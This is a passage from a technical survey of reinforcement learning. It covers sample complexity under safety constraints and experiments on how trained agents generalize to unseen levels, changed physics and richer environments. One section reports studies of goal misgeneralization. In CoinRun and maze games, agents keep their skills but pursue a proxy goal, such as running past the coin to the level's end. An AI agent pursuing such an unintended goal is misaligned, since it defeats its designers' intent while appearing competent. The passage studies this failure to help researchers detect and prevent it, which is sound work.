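The minimum is the smallest margin by which a policy satisfies any of its constraints, and ζ is the maximum of this margin over all policies. If the drone's only constraint is the limit of 4 close steps, ζ = 4 because the detour has no close steps.

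Under strict feasibility, a small ζ increases the number of samples because the training algorithm has only estimates of the expected costs. To be confident of meeting the limit, it has to aim for a slightly stricter one. Vaswani and colleagues' analysis shows how large this buffer can be:

1. A buffer of size Δ lowers the achievable return by about λΔ, where λ is the multiplier at the saddle point. The drone has λ = 2, so tightening its limit from 4 to 3.9 lowers the return by 0.2.
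2. The multiplier is at most the difference in return between the best compliant policy and the policy with the largest margin, divided by ζ. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) includes a bound of this form. For the drone, it gives (−32 + 40) / 4 = 2, which is exact.
3. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, discounted returns can differ by at most 1/(1 − γ). To keep the loss below ε in every case, the buffer has to be no larger than about ε(1 − γ)ζ.
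4. The estimation error has to fit inside the buffer. With N samples per state and action, the error is about 1/√(N(1 − γ)³). Setting this equal to the buffer gives N ≈ 1 / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²).

Halving ζ therefore halves the buffer and quadruples the number of samples. Vaswani and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so a better algorithm could not remove this dependence on ζ. They constructed a family of CMDPs that differ only slightly in their transition probabilities and showed that no algorithm can reliably find a suitable policy for all of them with fewer samples, up to logarithmic factors.

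The proof covers problems with one constraint, but the worst case with several constraints requires at least as many samples. Listing the same constraint six times doesn't change a problem's margin or solution, so the problem still needs just as many samples.

Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, found the same unavoidable factor of 1/ζ² in tasks that run indefinitely and count all rewards equally. Their analysis also covers a single constraint.

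Adding a constraint can reduce ζ but never increase it. For any given policy, the minimum over the longer list of constraints is no larger than the minimum over the original list. Since this is true of every policy, it's also true of the best one.

How much ζ shrinks depends on the constraint. A redundant one, such as a limit of 4 steps within 30 centimetres of people, leaves the drone's ζ at 4. Suppose instead that the new constraint limits steps above head height to an average of 7, and that the detour spends 10 steps at that height while the corridor spends none. This constraint conflicts with the original one, because taking the corridor more often reduces the number of high steps but increases the number of close ones. (When a neural network is trained, this conflict can appear as gradients that push the policy in opposing directions.) The largest joint margin is now only 0.5, which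 the drone achieves by taking the corridor with probability 0.35, for an average of 3.5 close steps and 6.5 high ones.

| Change to the drone's problem | Number of constraints | ζ | Effect on the 1/ζ² factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original limit of 4 close steps | 1 | 4 | × 1 |
| Add the redundant 30-centimetre limit | 2 | 4 | × 1 |
| Add the conflicting height limit | 2 | 0.5 | × 64 |
| Tighten the original limit to 2 | 1 | 2 | × 4 |
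| Tighten the original limit to 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | × 1,600 |

These factors describe the worst case for each margin, but a particular problem may be easier. With the height limit, for example, the best policy still takes the corridor with probability 0.4, and a small buffer on the close steps reduces performance no more than before. But a buffer of more than 0.5 on both limits would rule out every policy, whereas the original problem allowed a buffer of up to 4.

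A designer may not know ζ in advance. For one constraint, Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate it to within a factor of 2, but the number of extra samples this requires also grows with 1/ζ². Buckley and colleagues say ζ is hard to estimate in practice, but their algorithm works with any positive underestimate, though it then needs more samples.

Assuming a simulator that can start from any state is a strong assumption, because a real drone has to fly to a state before it can learn what happens there. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, February 2026) showed that learning without such a simulator need not be fundamentally harder. Its algorithm learns from complete episodes of H steps. Under relaxed feasibility, it needs about SAH³/ε² episodes, which matches the lower bound for learning without constraints. Under strict feasibility, it needs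 about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), in line with the simulator result. The algorithm assumes that the designer already has a safe policy and knows its expected cost. The paper covers only one constraint and leaves multiple constraints to future work.

These results concern the final policy, and training it may take many unsafe episodes. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) instead requires the policy used in every training episode to keep its expected costs within all m limits. The algorithm must start with a known policy whose expected costs are strictly below every limit, because it does not yet have the data to find one.

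If some violation during training is acceptable, the margin matters much less. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) gives an algorithm for which, when the constraints are drawn from a fixed distribution, total violation over T episodes grows only with √T, even if no policy satisfies the constraints with a margin. The average violation per episode therefore shrinks towards zero. In this total, episodes that satisfy the constraints do not offset those that violate them.

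### Limits that hold at every moment

A drone can stay within a limit on its average battery use and still run out of charge and crash on one flight in ten. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study limits that a cumulative cost must not exceed at any step of any episode. Such limits make the problem computationally harder, even when all the transition probabilities are known and no data is needed.

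The problem is hard partly because the policy has to track how much of a resource it has used. Suppose the drone has 2 units of charge. The first leg of its flight uses 1 or 2 units, depending on the wind, and an optional second leg uses 1. A policy that tracks the charge used can fly the second leg whenever there is enough left, but a policy that doesn't must always skip it, in case the first leg used both units. Adding the running total to the state solves this, but the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

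McMahan and Zhu proved that finding the best policy is NP-complete even with one state, two actions and one constraint. NP-complete problems have no algorithm that is fast in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. A delivery drone faces the same problem if it has to accept or decline each order in a series, where each order brings in a payment and uses some of the battery.

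With two or more constraints, even finding a policy that obeys the limits is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. With a single constraint, it is enough to find the policy that uses the least of the limited resource and check whether it stays within the limit. With two, there may be no policy that is best for both. Suppose the delivery drone also has to pay a fee at the end of the day without going into debt. Declining every order saves the battery but leaves the fee unpaid, while accepting every order may drain the battery. Finding a set of orders that meets both constraints means solving a knapsack problem.

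The hardness result shows a sharp difference between one constraint and two, which the bounds for expected costs do not. When limits apply only to expected costs and the policy may randomize, linear programming finds an optimal policy efficiently. But the hardness result is also about the worst case, and two redundant battery limits, for example, would be no harder to satisfy than one.

Approximation makes many of these problems manageable. McMahan and Zhu round each running total to a coarse grid, which leaves far fewer totals to track. The resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy that stays within the budget, and it exceeds the budget by at most a chosen amount ε. In a test with one constraint, their exact method took about a minute on a 15-step task, while the approximation handled 100 steps in about 2 seconds.

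The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of constraints grows, because the grid needs a separate dimension for each constraint. In a 100-step task with costs between 0 and 1 per step and a permitted overrun of 1, each added constraint multiplies the bound on computing time by 100², or 10,000. The bound is polynomial only if the number of constraints is fixed.

Running the same method with the budget reduced by ε keeps the policy within the original limit, but even a small reduction can make the policy earn much less. For example, if the only valuable order needs exactly 10 units of charge, reducing the budget from 10 to 9.9 rules it out.

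*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) removes this drawback for a single constraint. Its method rounds the returns instead of the costs, so it can find a policy that fully obeys the limit and has a nearly optimal return. The method also handles limits on expected cost when the policy must be deterministic. With two or more such constraints, no comparable guarantee is possible unless P = NP.

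Allowing policies to exceed constraint limits slightly makes a much wider range of problems tractable. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) presents a polynomial-time method that achieves the optimal return while exceeding the limits by at most ε. It can combine constraints of different types, and it covers deterministic policies under several limits on expected cost.

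### From tables to neural networks

Most of these results are for tabular problems, in which an algorithm treats every state separately. Their bounds grow with the number of states, which makes them useless for a policy that reads camera images. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible values. A neural network can learn from far less data because it treats similar images similarly, which tabular bounds don't account for.

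The guarantees also rely on steps that neural networks only approximate. Buckley and colleagues assume that their algorithm finds the exact best policy for the current multipliers every time, but training a network does not ensure this. If the policy violates a constraint, we cannot tell from the theory whether the cause is a narrow margin, a poorly trained network or an unstable multiplier.

Some newer work goes beyond tables. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) assumes that the problem is linear in a list of features of the states and actions. It treats one constraint, and the Slater constant again determines the difficulty. In *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs*, the algorithm also has to learn the features. Its bounds on total lost return and total violation grow with K^(3/4)/ζ over K rounds of training. The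 bound on the average per round therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/K^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The paper proves no matching lower bound, so a better algorithm may exist. The features it learns also have a much simpler structure than a deep network.

All these bounds assume that the policy will act in the same CMDP that supplied the training data, so they do not address changes in context. The drone example suggests one way a narrow margin could matter when the context changes. With both the close-step and height limits, the drone complies if it takes the corridor with a probability between 0.3 and 0.4. Suppose stronger wind raises the number of close steps in the corridor from 10 to 14. The close-step limit now requires a probability below 0.29, while the height limit still requires at least 0.3, so no mixture of the two routes complies. Without the height limit,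 the drone could still comply by taking the detour.

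## Experiments with unseen levels and changed dynamics

Until about 2018, researchers usually tested a game-playing agent on the same game it had trained on. The standard benchmark was a collection of Atari games that vary little from one episode to the next, so a high score could come from skill or from a memorized sequence of moves. To tell the two apart, several groups began changing something between training and testing.

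### One altered detail in an Atari game

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the Atari game Amidar so that they could edit it. The player walks along a grid of 88 line segments and earns reward the first time it crosses each one. Touching any of the five enemies ends the episode. They trained a deep Q-network, which estimates the return of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate, and started every training game from the same position. Then they tested the agent with one segment already filled in. This left the player slightly closer to finishing the board, but the agent's reward fell to about a tenth of its usual level.

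Filling between one and four segments, or moving the player's starting position, hurt the agent's performance most. The agent mostly stood still, and an enemy often caught it before it crossed one segment. To check whether the edited boards were harder, Witty and colleagues trained new agents on them. These agents earned 77 percent of the original agent's normal reward with segments filled in and 90 percent with random starting positions. The edited boards were therefore still quite playable, but the original agent had not learned to play them.

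Starting each training episode with 50 random actions nearly doubled the agent's reward on the edited boards. Training until the score stopped improving led to slightly worse performance on those boards than stopping earlier. Both results come from one game and one type of agent, but they fit the idea that the agent had learned a route.

### Changed physics

In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) varied the physics of six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and making a one-legged robot hop. Each task had a default version with fixed physical parameters, a random version that drew them from a range around the defaults, and an extreme version that drew every one of them from just outside that range. For example, the density of the hopping robot's torso was 1,000 by default, between 750 and 1,250 in the random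 version, and either 500 to 750 or 1,250 to 1,500 in the extreme version.

The researchers counted how often a policy reached a set goal, such as walking 20 metres. Their interpolation score is the success rate of policies trained and tested on the random version. Their extrapolation score is the geometric mean of the success rates of policies trained on default and tested on random, trained on default and tested on extreme, and trained on random and tested on extreme.

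The experiments used two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, each alone and combined with one of two methods designed to improve generalization. EPOpt updates the policy mainly on the worst tenth of its training episodes. RL² gives the policy a memory that lasts for two episodes with the same physics, so it can adapt in the second. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the six tasks. Only the RL² rows use networks with memory.

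| Method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. A2C balanced the pole in 100 percent of interpolation tests and 93.6 percent of extrapolation tests. On the hopping robot, PPO's success rate was 85.5 percent in the default version, 39.7 percent on interpolation and 10.4 percent on extrapolation.

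Packer and colleagues concluded that the plain algorithms generalized better than the specialized methods. This was useful advice for anyone with a similar training budget (15,000 episodes), but it is weak evidence against the ideas behind those methods, because three of the four specialized combinations did badly even on the default tasks and so had little skill to carry over. LEEP's results on StarPilot have the same problem. The fourth combination, EPOpt with PPO, did learn. It beat plain PPO on the three tasks with continuous actions and lost to it on the other three.

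The size of the drop also depends on the design of the test. The researchers chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the default version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. Two of the three success rates in the extrapolation score come from policies trained without any variation, so the score is a poor measure of how far a policy trained on varied physics can generalize beyond its training range.

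A single policy also may not be able to do well in all conditions. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2019) argues that a benchmark should have one policy that is optimal on all its training and test tasks. Changed physics can easily break this rule, for example if the best push for a light torso topples a heavy one. A policy that can't tell the torsos apart then faces the same problem as the agent with two unmarked buttons, and more training can't remove the whole drop in performance.

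### Procgen and the number of training levels

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) introduced Procgen in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. It is a set of 16 games with an almost unlimited supply of levels. A generator determines each level's layout and artwork, and where and when objects appear. The agent sees an image of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses among 15 actions. In the standard test of generalization, it trains on 500 fixed levels for 200 million steps, which took about 24 hours per game on a graphics processor, and then plays levels from the generator's full range. An easier setting with 200 levels and 25 million steps needs less computation, and many later studies use it.

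To find out how many levels an agent needs, Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and compared their performance on the training levels and on unseen levels in each game. With small training sets, the agents performed far worse on unseen levels in almost every game. Their performance on unseen levels improved as the sets grew, but in some games the gap closed only at around 10,000 levels.

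More surprisingly, once the training set passes a certain size, adding levels also raises the score on the training levels in many games. In supervised learning, a larger training set commonly lowers training performance. Every agent trained for 200 million steps, which is 2 million per level with 100 levels and only 2,000 per level with 100,000. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set acts as a curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help with others. So variety, which is one meaning of complexity, made these games easier to learn and improved the test score.

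The researchers also imitated the older Atari set-up by giving the agent the same levels in the same order and ending the episode at any failure. The agent rarely got past the twentieth level, but in most games it became competent at the first several. Its training score rose steadily, yet tests with the levels shuffled showed that it had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Larger networks trained faster and did better on unseen levels, while a small network often used for Atari almost completely failed to train. By contrast, Witty and colleagues had found that shrinking some layers helped on Amidar. This may be because their agent had only one board to learn, so extra capacity mostly helped it memorize.

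PPO can close the gap between training and test performance when it has enough training levels, so Procgen's standard tests are hard partly because they deliberately restrict the training set. Their results show how much an agent can learn from a few hundred levels, not the limit of what reinforcement learning can do with more.

### Dangerous failures on unseen levels

A lower average score can hide the failures that matter most. OATML, a machine learning group at Oxford, counted how often agents ended up in lava on levels they had not seen. The same generator produced the training and test levels, so the test levels weren't strictly out-of-distribution, but agents that performed perfectly in training could still fail dangerously on them.

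In a simple grid world, two additions to the agents together reduced the number of catastrophes without reducing the share of levels solved, even when there were few training levels. The first averaged the value estimates of nine networks, so that one network's overestimate of the value of stepping into lava counted for less. The second was a classifier that blocked any action with a predicted probability of catastrophe above 50 percent.

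Averaging did not significantly help in CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A jump can take about five steps to land in lava, and the agent can't change course in mid-air. OATML suspects that averaging made successive actions less consistent, which can ruin a jump even though it does no harm in a grid world. Disagreement among the five trained agents helped predict a catastrophe one step ahead when they had trained on only 10 levels. It helped less when they had trained on 200 levels, or when the prediction covered the next 10 steps. For an agent with momentum, a warning one step ahead may come after the fatal jump has begun.

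### Competent behaviour with the wrong goal

The agents that stood still in Amidar had lost their skill, but an agent can also keep its skill and use it for something its designers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They always placed the coin at the right-hand end of the level during training, then placed it randomly in testing. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

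The reward was correct throughout, since the agent earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. But "get the coin" and "go right" produce the same behaviour on every training level, so both earn the same training score. The epistemic POMDP describes the same problem, except that here the uncertainty is about the goal instead of the labels or the map.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. Training on many levels had not prevented it, because the generator varied the obstacles but not the coin's position, and only a change in that position could distinguish the two goals.

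In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. In testing, the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. It still relied on location when the training levels placed the cheese anywhere in a small region near the corner, and stopped only when the region was quite large. In another game, an agent needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for the chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When test levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need.

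One of their examples is less convincing as a failure. An agent trained to reach a yellow line was tested with a red line and a yellow gem, and it usually went to the gem. Nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so the result shows which feature the agent prefers. Whether that preference is wrong depends on what the designer intended. In CoinRun, by contrast, going to the coin is optimal on every training and test level.

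An agent's goal can be hard to identify. PPO trains a second network, the critic, alongside the policy to estimate future reward. In CoinRun, the critic gave the highest values to states beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the states that the critic had rated highest. The policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

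Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test of whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some reward or by a rule followed without any goal. If pursuit of a reward makes the path more probable and the agent still earns little of the intended reward, its goal has misgeneralized. In a small grid world, the test correctly separated an agent heading for the wrong square from one that had memorized a route and got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

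Displaced coins may not correct a wrong goal if they are very rare in training, because they then barely affect the average return, as with the rare 1.6-kilogram drone. Training can instead minimize the largest regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible return on a level. Missing a displaced coin then counts for the full 10 points however rare such levels are, as long as training can generate them.

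*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a general version of this contrast. In its grid-world experiments, training on randomly varied environments (domain randomization) produced goal misgeneralization. Methods that searched for high-regret levels were more robust, although they did not always find the policy required by the theory.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained PPO on eight Procgen games and compared its scores with those of a player pressing buttons at random. On Heist, a maze game with locked doors, the agent averaged 6.94 on training levels after 25 million training steps, against 3.54 for random play. On unseen levels, the agent averaged 3.00 and random play 3.15. A level scores either 0 or 10, so the agent solved about 69 percent of the training levels and 30 percent of the unseen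 ones. None of the agent's skill measurably carried over to unseen levels, but the gap of 3.94 between its two scores would look like ordinary overfitting without the comparison with random play.

Scores also depend on how the tester turns a policy into actions. PPO's policy assigns a probability to each of the 15 actions, and the tester can either sample an action from those probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Miner, after 8 million steps, the same trained networks scored 5.93 on unseen levels with sampling and 0.60 when always taking the most probable action. Random play scored 1.17. A likely explanation is that an agent with no randomness repeats a failing move forever, as Ghosh's agents did when they ran into a wall. In Fruitbot, however, always taking the most probable action scored higher than sampling.

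Keshari examined the code behind 12 earlier Procgen projects and found that 11 tested on unseen levels. All 11 drew actions at random when testing agents of this type, but nine never made this choice explicit in their testing code. Drawing actions at random does not invalidate their results, because they treated training and test levels alike, but it makes their scores unreliable to compare with those from a study that does not draw actions at random. Keshari's own experiments used small training budgets and few runs per game, so the exact scores may not carry over to better-trained agents.

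*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) calls Maze and Heist the hardest Procgen games for generalization and reports that, until recently, methods had improved only slightly on a random walk. ExpGen's results show that at least Maze is tractable for a method that explores.

More recently, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, trained agents on 200 levels of every game in the suite. The agents' average normalized test score was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for PPO, on a scale where 0 is roughly the score of a policy trained without seeing the screen and 1 is roughly the maximum. The median rose only from 0.38 to 0.40. Most of the improvement came from games with frequent rewards, such as BigFish and StarPilot, while Chaser, Heist and Maze remained difficult. The paper compares its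 method only with PPO. IDAAC and ExpGen had already beaten PPO by wide margins on some games, so 0.40 may not be the best available result.

Because testing an agent on many unseen levels takes time, Moulin, Elbers and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, tried to predict the result from the agent's network alone. They trained 3,000 CoinRun agents on 20 levels each and measured each agent's average reward on 500 unseen levels. They then trained a second network to predict that reward from simple statistics of the agent's weights, such as their variance in each layer. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with the measured rewards, accounting for about a third of the variation. In Minigrid, a much simpler maze environment, the correlation was 0.89.

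The researchers then added the prediction to PPO's training objective, and the resulting agents averaged higher reward on unseen levels. But the predictor may mostly detect how much an agent has learned. It was trained to predict reward on unseen levels, not the gap, and an agent that has learned nothing scores badly on both training and unseen levels. The CoinRun agents had also trained for only 150,000 steps, so many may have learned little. A stronger test would compare agents that do equally well on their training levels.

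*KAGE-Bench*, a benchmark based on a two-dimensional platform game, is designed to isolate the causes of failure. It has 34 pairs of training and test conditions, each of which isolates a visual change. New backgrounds and lighting often made a standard PPO agent fail completely, while changes to the character's appearance did much less harm. In several tests the agent kept moving forward but no longer completed the task. An agent rewarded for progress could still get a respectable return in such a test.

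### Can these tests rank algorithms?

PPO dates from about 2016, and variants of it are still in heavy use. Vinitsky (2026) argues in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms* that this is because researchers have no agreed way to tell which algorithms are better, not because better ones are lacking. As a result, knowledge doesn't accumulate. Inconsistent statistics are part of the problem, but Vinitsky considers the lack of a ranking procedure more important. On this view, every paper about a new algorithm implicitly makes a claim about generalization, because a better score on Atari matters only if the improvement carries over to some other problem, which the paper usually doesn't name.

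The experiments above give this argument considerable support. EPOpt helped PPO on three of Packer and colleagues' tasks and hurt it on the other three. LEEP's results against PPO were also mixed across Procgen. Averaging over each suite would rank the methods, but the ranking would depend on which tasks the designers included. Someone with a new problem would still need to know which tasks it resembles.

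Claims about training conditions have held up better than claims about algorithms, and they explain more about why a policy fails. Adding levels improved test scores across Procgen, and more varied starts helped in Amidar. Moving a few coins changed what agents pursued in CoinRun. Each of these experiments kept the algorithm fixed and changed the training data, so the conclusion doesn't depend on ranking algorithms.

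### From games to physical systems

Games are good for establishing causes. Langosco and colleagues could move the coin and leave everything else alone, which would be difficult with a robot in a warehouse. OATML could run agents through 1,000 test levels because falling into simulated lava did no real harm. If none of 1,000 random levels had ended in lava, the true rate could still have been as high as about 0.3 percent (at 95 percent confidence). That figure would apply only to levels from the same generator.

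The size of an effect in a game is little guide to its size in a physical machine. In Procgen, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and levels differ mostly in layout and appearance. Background artwork doesn't affect a drone that reads its position and velocity from sensors, but a worn rotor, a delayed signal or a gust of wind may. Packer and colleagues' tasks are closer to the drone's situation because they vary mass, friction and power. But each task varies only two or three parameters, which people chose knowing what the simulator could represent. A real machine can differ from its simulator in ways that nobody thought to include, and adding more held-out levels from that simulator will not test for those differences.

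A good score on unseen levels is therefore weak evidence that a policy is ready for a physical system. A bad score is more informative when the game and the physical system share the feature that caused the failure. For example, if a delivery drone's simulator always puts the landing pad beside a wall, the coin experiment gives the drone's designers a good reason to move the pad in the simulator before the first real flight.

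## Experiments that make the environment harder or richer

Training on more levels usually improves a policy's performance on new ones. A designer can also change what each level contains, for example by adding furniture, stronger wind or longer routes to a drone simulator. The extra complexity might lead the drone to learn a more general way of flying, or it might create more situations than training can cover. Researchers have found both effects, depending on the kind of complexity they added.

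### How much of the environment training covers

If a simulator varies ten independent factors, such as the drone's mass, the wind speed and the lighting, and each has five possible values, there are 5¹⁰ possible contexts, or about 9.8 million. A training set of 500 levels, the number used in Procgen's standard test, covers about 0.005 percent of them. An eleventh factor with five values multiplies the total by five, so the same 500 levels cover about 0.001 percent.

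This count treats every context as a separate problem, which is often too pessimistic. In 500 random levels, each value of each factor appears about 100 times, each pair of values about 20 times, and each combination of three about 4 times. If the right thrust depends only on mass and wind, training covers the relevant cases well. The 0.005 percent figure is a fair summary only if all ten factors interact in ways the policy can't learn from simpler combinations.

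Some changes to the environment may hardly affect how well a policy performs. *Contextualize Me* (2022) trained an agent on the default version of a pendulum task and then varied one property at a time. The agent did about equally well whatever the range of starting angles and speeds, but it often failed when the pendulum's dynamics changed.

Tasks may also share parts. *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025) describes CompoSuite, a benchmark that combines four robot arms, four objects, four obstacles and four objectives into 256 tasks. A policy that learned each part separately would have only 16 things to learn. *Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023), however, reports on agents trained on recorded data in which only one training task included a particular element, such as one of the arms. The agents did well on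 their training tasks but failed on new combinations that included that element. A network built from separate modules for the parts showed some signs of generalizing.

A policy can handle more objects than it trained with. The agent in *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels* (2024) learned to push three coloured cubes to matching goals and could then sort six. The part of the system that picks out objects in the image had already trained on six cubes, so only the policy had to extend to a larger number.

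More varied environments tend to need more training levels. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports that 1,000 levels were enough to close the generalization gap in MiniGrid's simple mazes, while Procgen needed more than 10,000, still a tiny share of the levels it can generate.

### When a small gap means little learning

Making an environment harder can shrink the generalization gap by lowering the training score. In Cobbe and colleagues' experiments with Procgen, agents trained on 500 levels had a relatively small gap in some games only because they played badly on both training and unseen levels.

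They also trained PPO on a single especially hard level in each of eight games. After 200 million steps, its average return was 0 in all eight. An agent that starts with random actions almost never reaches a reward on these levels, so it has nothing to learn from. Its generalization gap would still be small, because its return is 0 even on the training level.

A drop in success is also ambiguous, because it can mean that a policy failed to carry a learned skill to a new task or that the task was harder to learn in the first place. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow formal task specifications, compares simple robots with more complex ones, and fixed surroundings with moving ones. Success fell and safety violations rose as the robots or the surroundings became more complex. The paper attributes the results for complex robots to the difficulty of learning to control them,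 and the results for moving surroundings to added uncertainty. Both can make a task harder to learn, so telling the two explanations apart requires knowing how well a policy does when it trains directly on the harder version.

### Working up to a hard map

Liu and David (2026), in *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments*, used an 8-by-8 map of a burning forest. A fire engine starts in one corner and earns 10 points for reaching the opposite one. It loses 1 point if it drives into a burning square, which also ends the episode. Their program generated five easier variants of a hard map and rated each by the share of direct paths that fire blocked.

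An agent trained only on the hardest map for 300,000 steps had a 0 percent success rate there. An agent trained for 50,000 steps on each of the six maps, from easiest to hardest, succeeded 100 percent of the time. Training on just the last three maps, for 150,000 steps in total, was also enough, but training on just the last two was not. Agents trained on any one of the easier maps also failed on the hardest, with an average return of −1, the penalty for driving into a fire.

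Practising on several maps was not enough by itself. Liu and David also trained agents on 30 random sequences of six maps:

| Training steps per map | Generated curriculum | Random sequences | Random sequences sorted by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 10% | 13% |
| 50,000 | 100% | 47% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 63% | 63% |

Sorting the random maps barely helped, so the choice of maps seems to have mattered more than their order. The difficulty rating was imperfect. The third map had only three burning squares and a moderate rating, but an agent trained on it alone earned no positive reward.

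This is strong evidence that agents can fail to learn in a hard environment but succeed if they train on easier ones first, at least on a small grid. It is weak evidence about generalization, because the test map was the last map of the curriculum. The agents used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each state and action. The start, the goal and the grid never changed, so values learned on an easy map could remain useful on a harder one. Training a neural network to handle new layouts is a different problem.

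Adjusting difficulty can also help agents handle new levels. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues got better performance from less data in some games by making levels harder or easier in response to the agent's results (*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, 2018). Automatic environment design also uses this idea.

### Agents built on language models

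A language model can serve as a policy by reading a description of the state and writing an action, such as "open fridge". *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) trained such agents by reinforcement learning in one domain at a time and tested them in three others. The four domains were an online shop (WebShop), a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban), a household (ALFWorld) and a science laboratory (SciWorld).

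Training on the laboratory domain best preserved performance in the other domains, followed by training on the puzzle, the shop and the household. The laboratory and the puzzle had both long state descriptions and long sequences of actions. The shop also had long descriptions but needed fewer actions, while the household needed many actions but had descriptions only about half as long. With only four domains, many other differences could explain this ranking, and the researchers call their evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

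"Best" here means the agents' scores dropped the least. In the comparison that included all four domains, every score outside the training domain fell below its starting level. For example, training on the puzzle raised success on the puzzle by 35.7 percentage points but lowered success in the laboratory from 18.0 to 13.0 percent.

Liu and colleagues then tested the effect of richer descriptions directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to half of the training episodes. The goals and the available actions stayed the same. Compared with training without the details, combined success in the other domains was 7 percent higher after household training, 33 percent higher after shop training and 6 percent higher after puzzle training, but eight of the nine scores stayed below their starting levels. The experiment didn't test whether longer plans also reduce the damage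 from narrow training.

Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, controlled complexity more tightly by using TextWorld, which generates text adventures with a chosen number of rooms, objects and solution steps. The table shows how agents based on a small language model performed after training on three kinds of four-step game.

| Training games | Success on new games of the same kind | Success with 8 rooms and 12 objects | Drop |
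|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms, 3 objects | 88% | 27% | 61 points |
| 8 rooms, 3 objects | 68% | 51% | 17 points |
| 2 rooms, 12 objects | 54% | 27% | 27 points |

Adding rooms made the training games harder and nearly doubled success on the hardest games, to 51 percent, the same as an agent trained directly on those games. Adding objects did not improve success on the hardest games. It cut the drop in success from the training games to the hardest games by more than half, but only because the agent did worse on the training games.

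An agent trained on an equal mix of the two harder kinds of game succeeded 34 percent of the time on the hardest games, less often than one trained only on games with more rooms. The effect of solution length is less clear because the only games with eight-step solutions also had 4 rooms and 6 objects, so all three properties changed at once. An agent trained on those games succeeded on them 59 percent of the time, compared with 12 to 21 percent for the agents in the table.

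Like control policies, these agents choose a sequence of actions from incomplete observations and learn from reward, mostly through PPO in Wang and Ammanabrolu's experiments. But a language model already has general abilities before reinforcement learning starts, so a lower score in another domain may mean that it has lost some of them. A drone policy trained from scratch has no earlier abilities to lose. TextWorld also has no momentum or sensor noise, and "go south" has the same effect every time. The results are therefore better evidence about reusable search and planning skills than about flying with a heavier load.

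### Small and large routing problems

Route planning tests the effect of problem size more cleanly, because researchers can add customers without changing the rules. A learned routing policy chooses which customer to visit next and receives a higher reward for a shorter total route.

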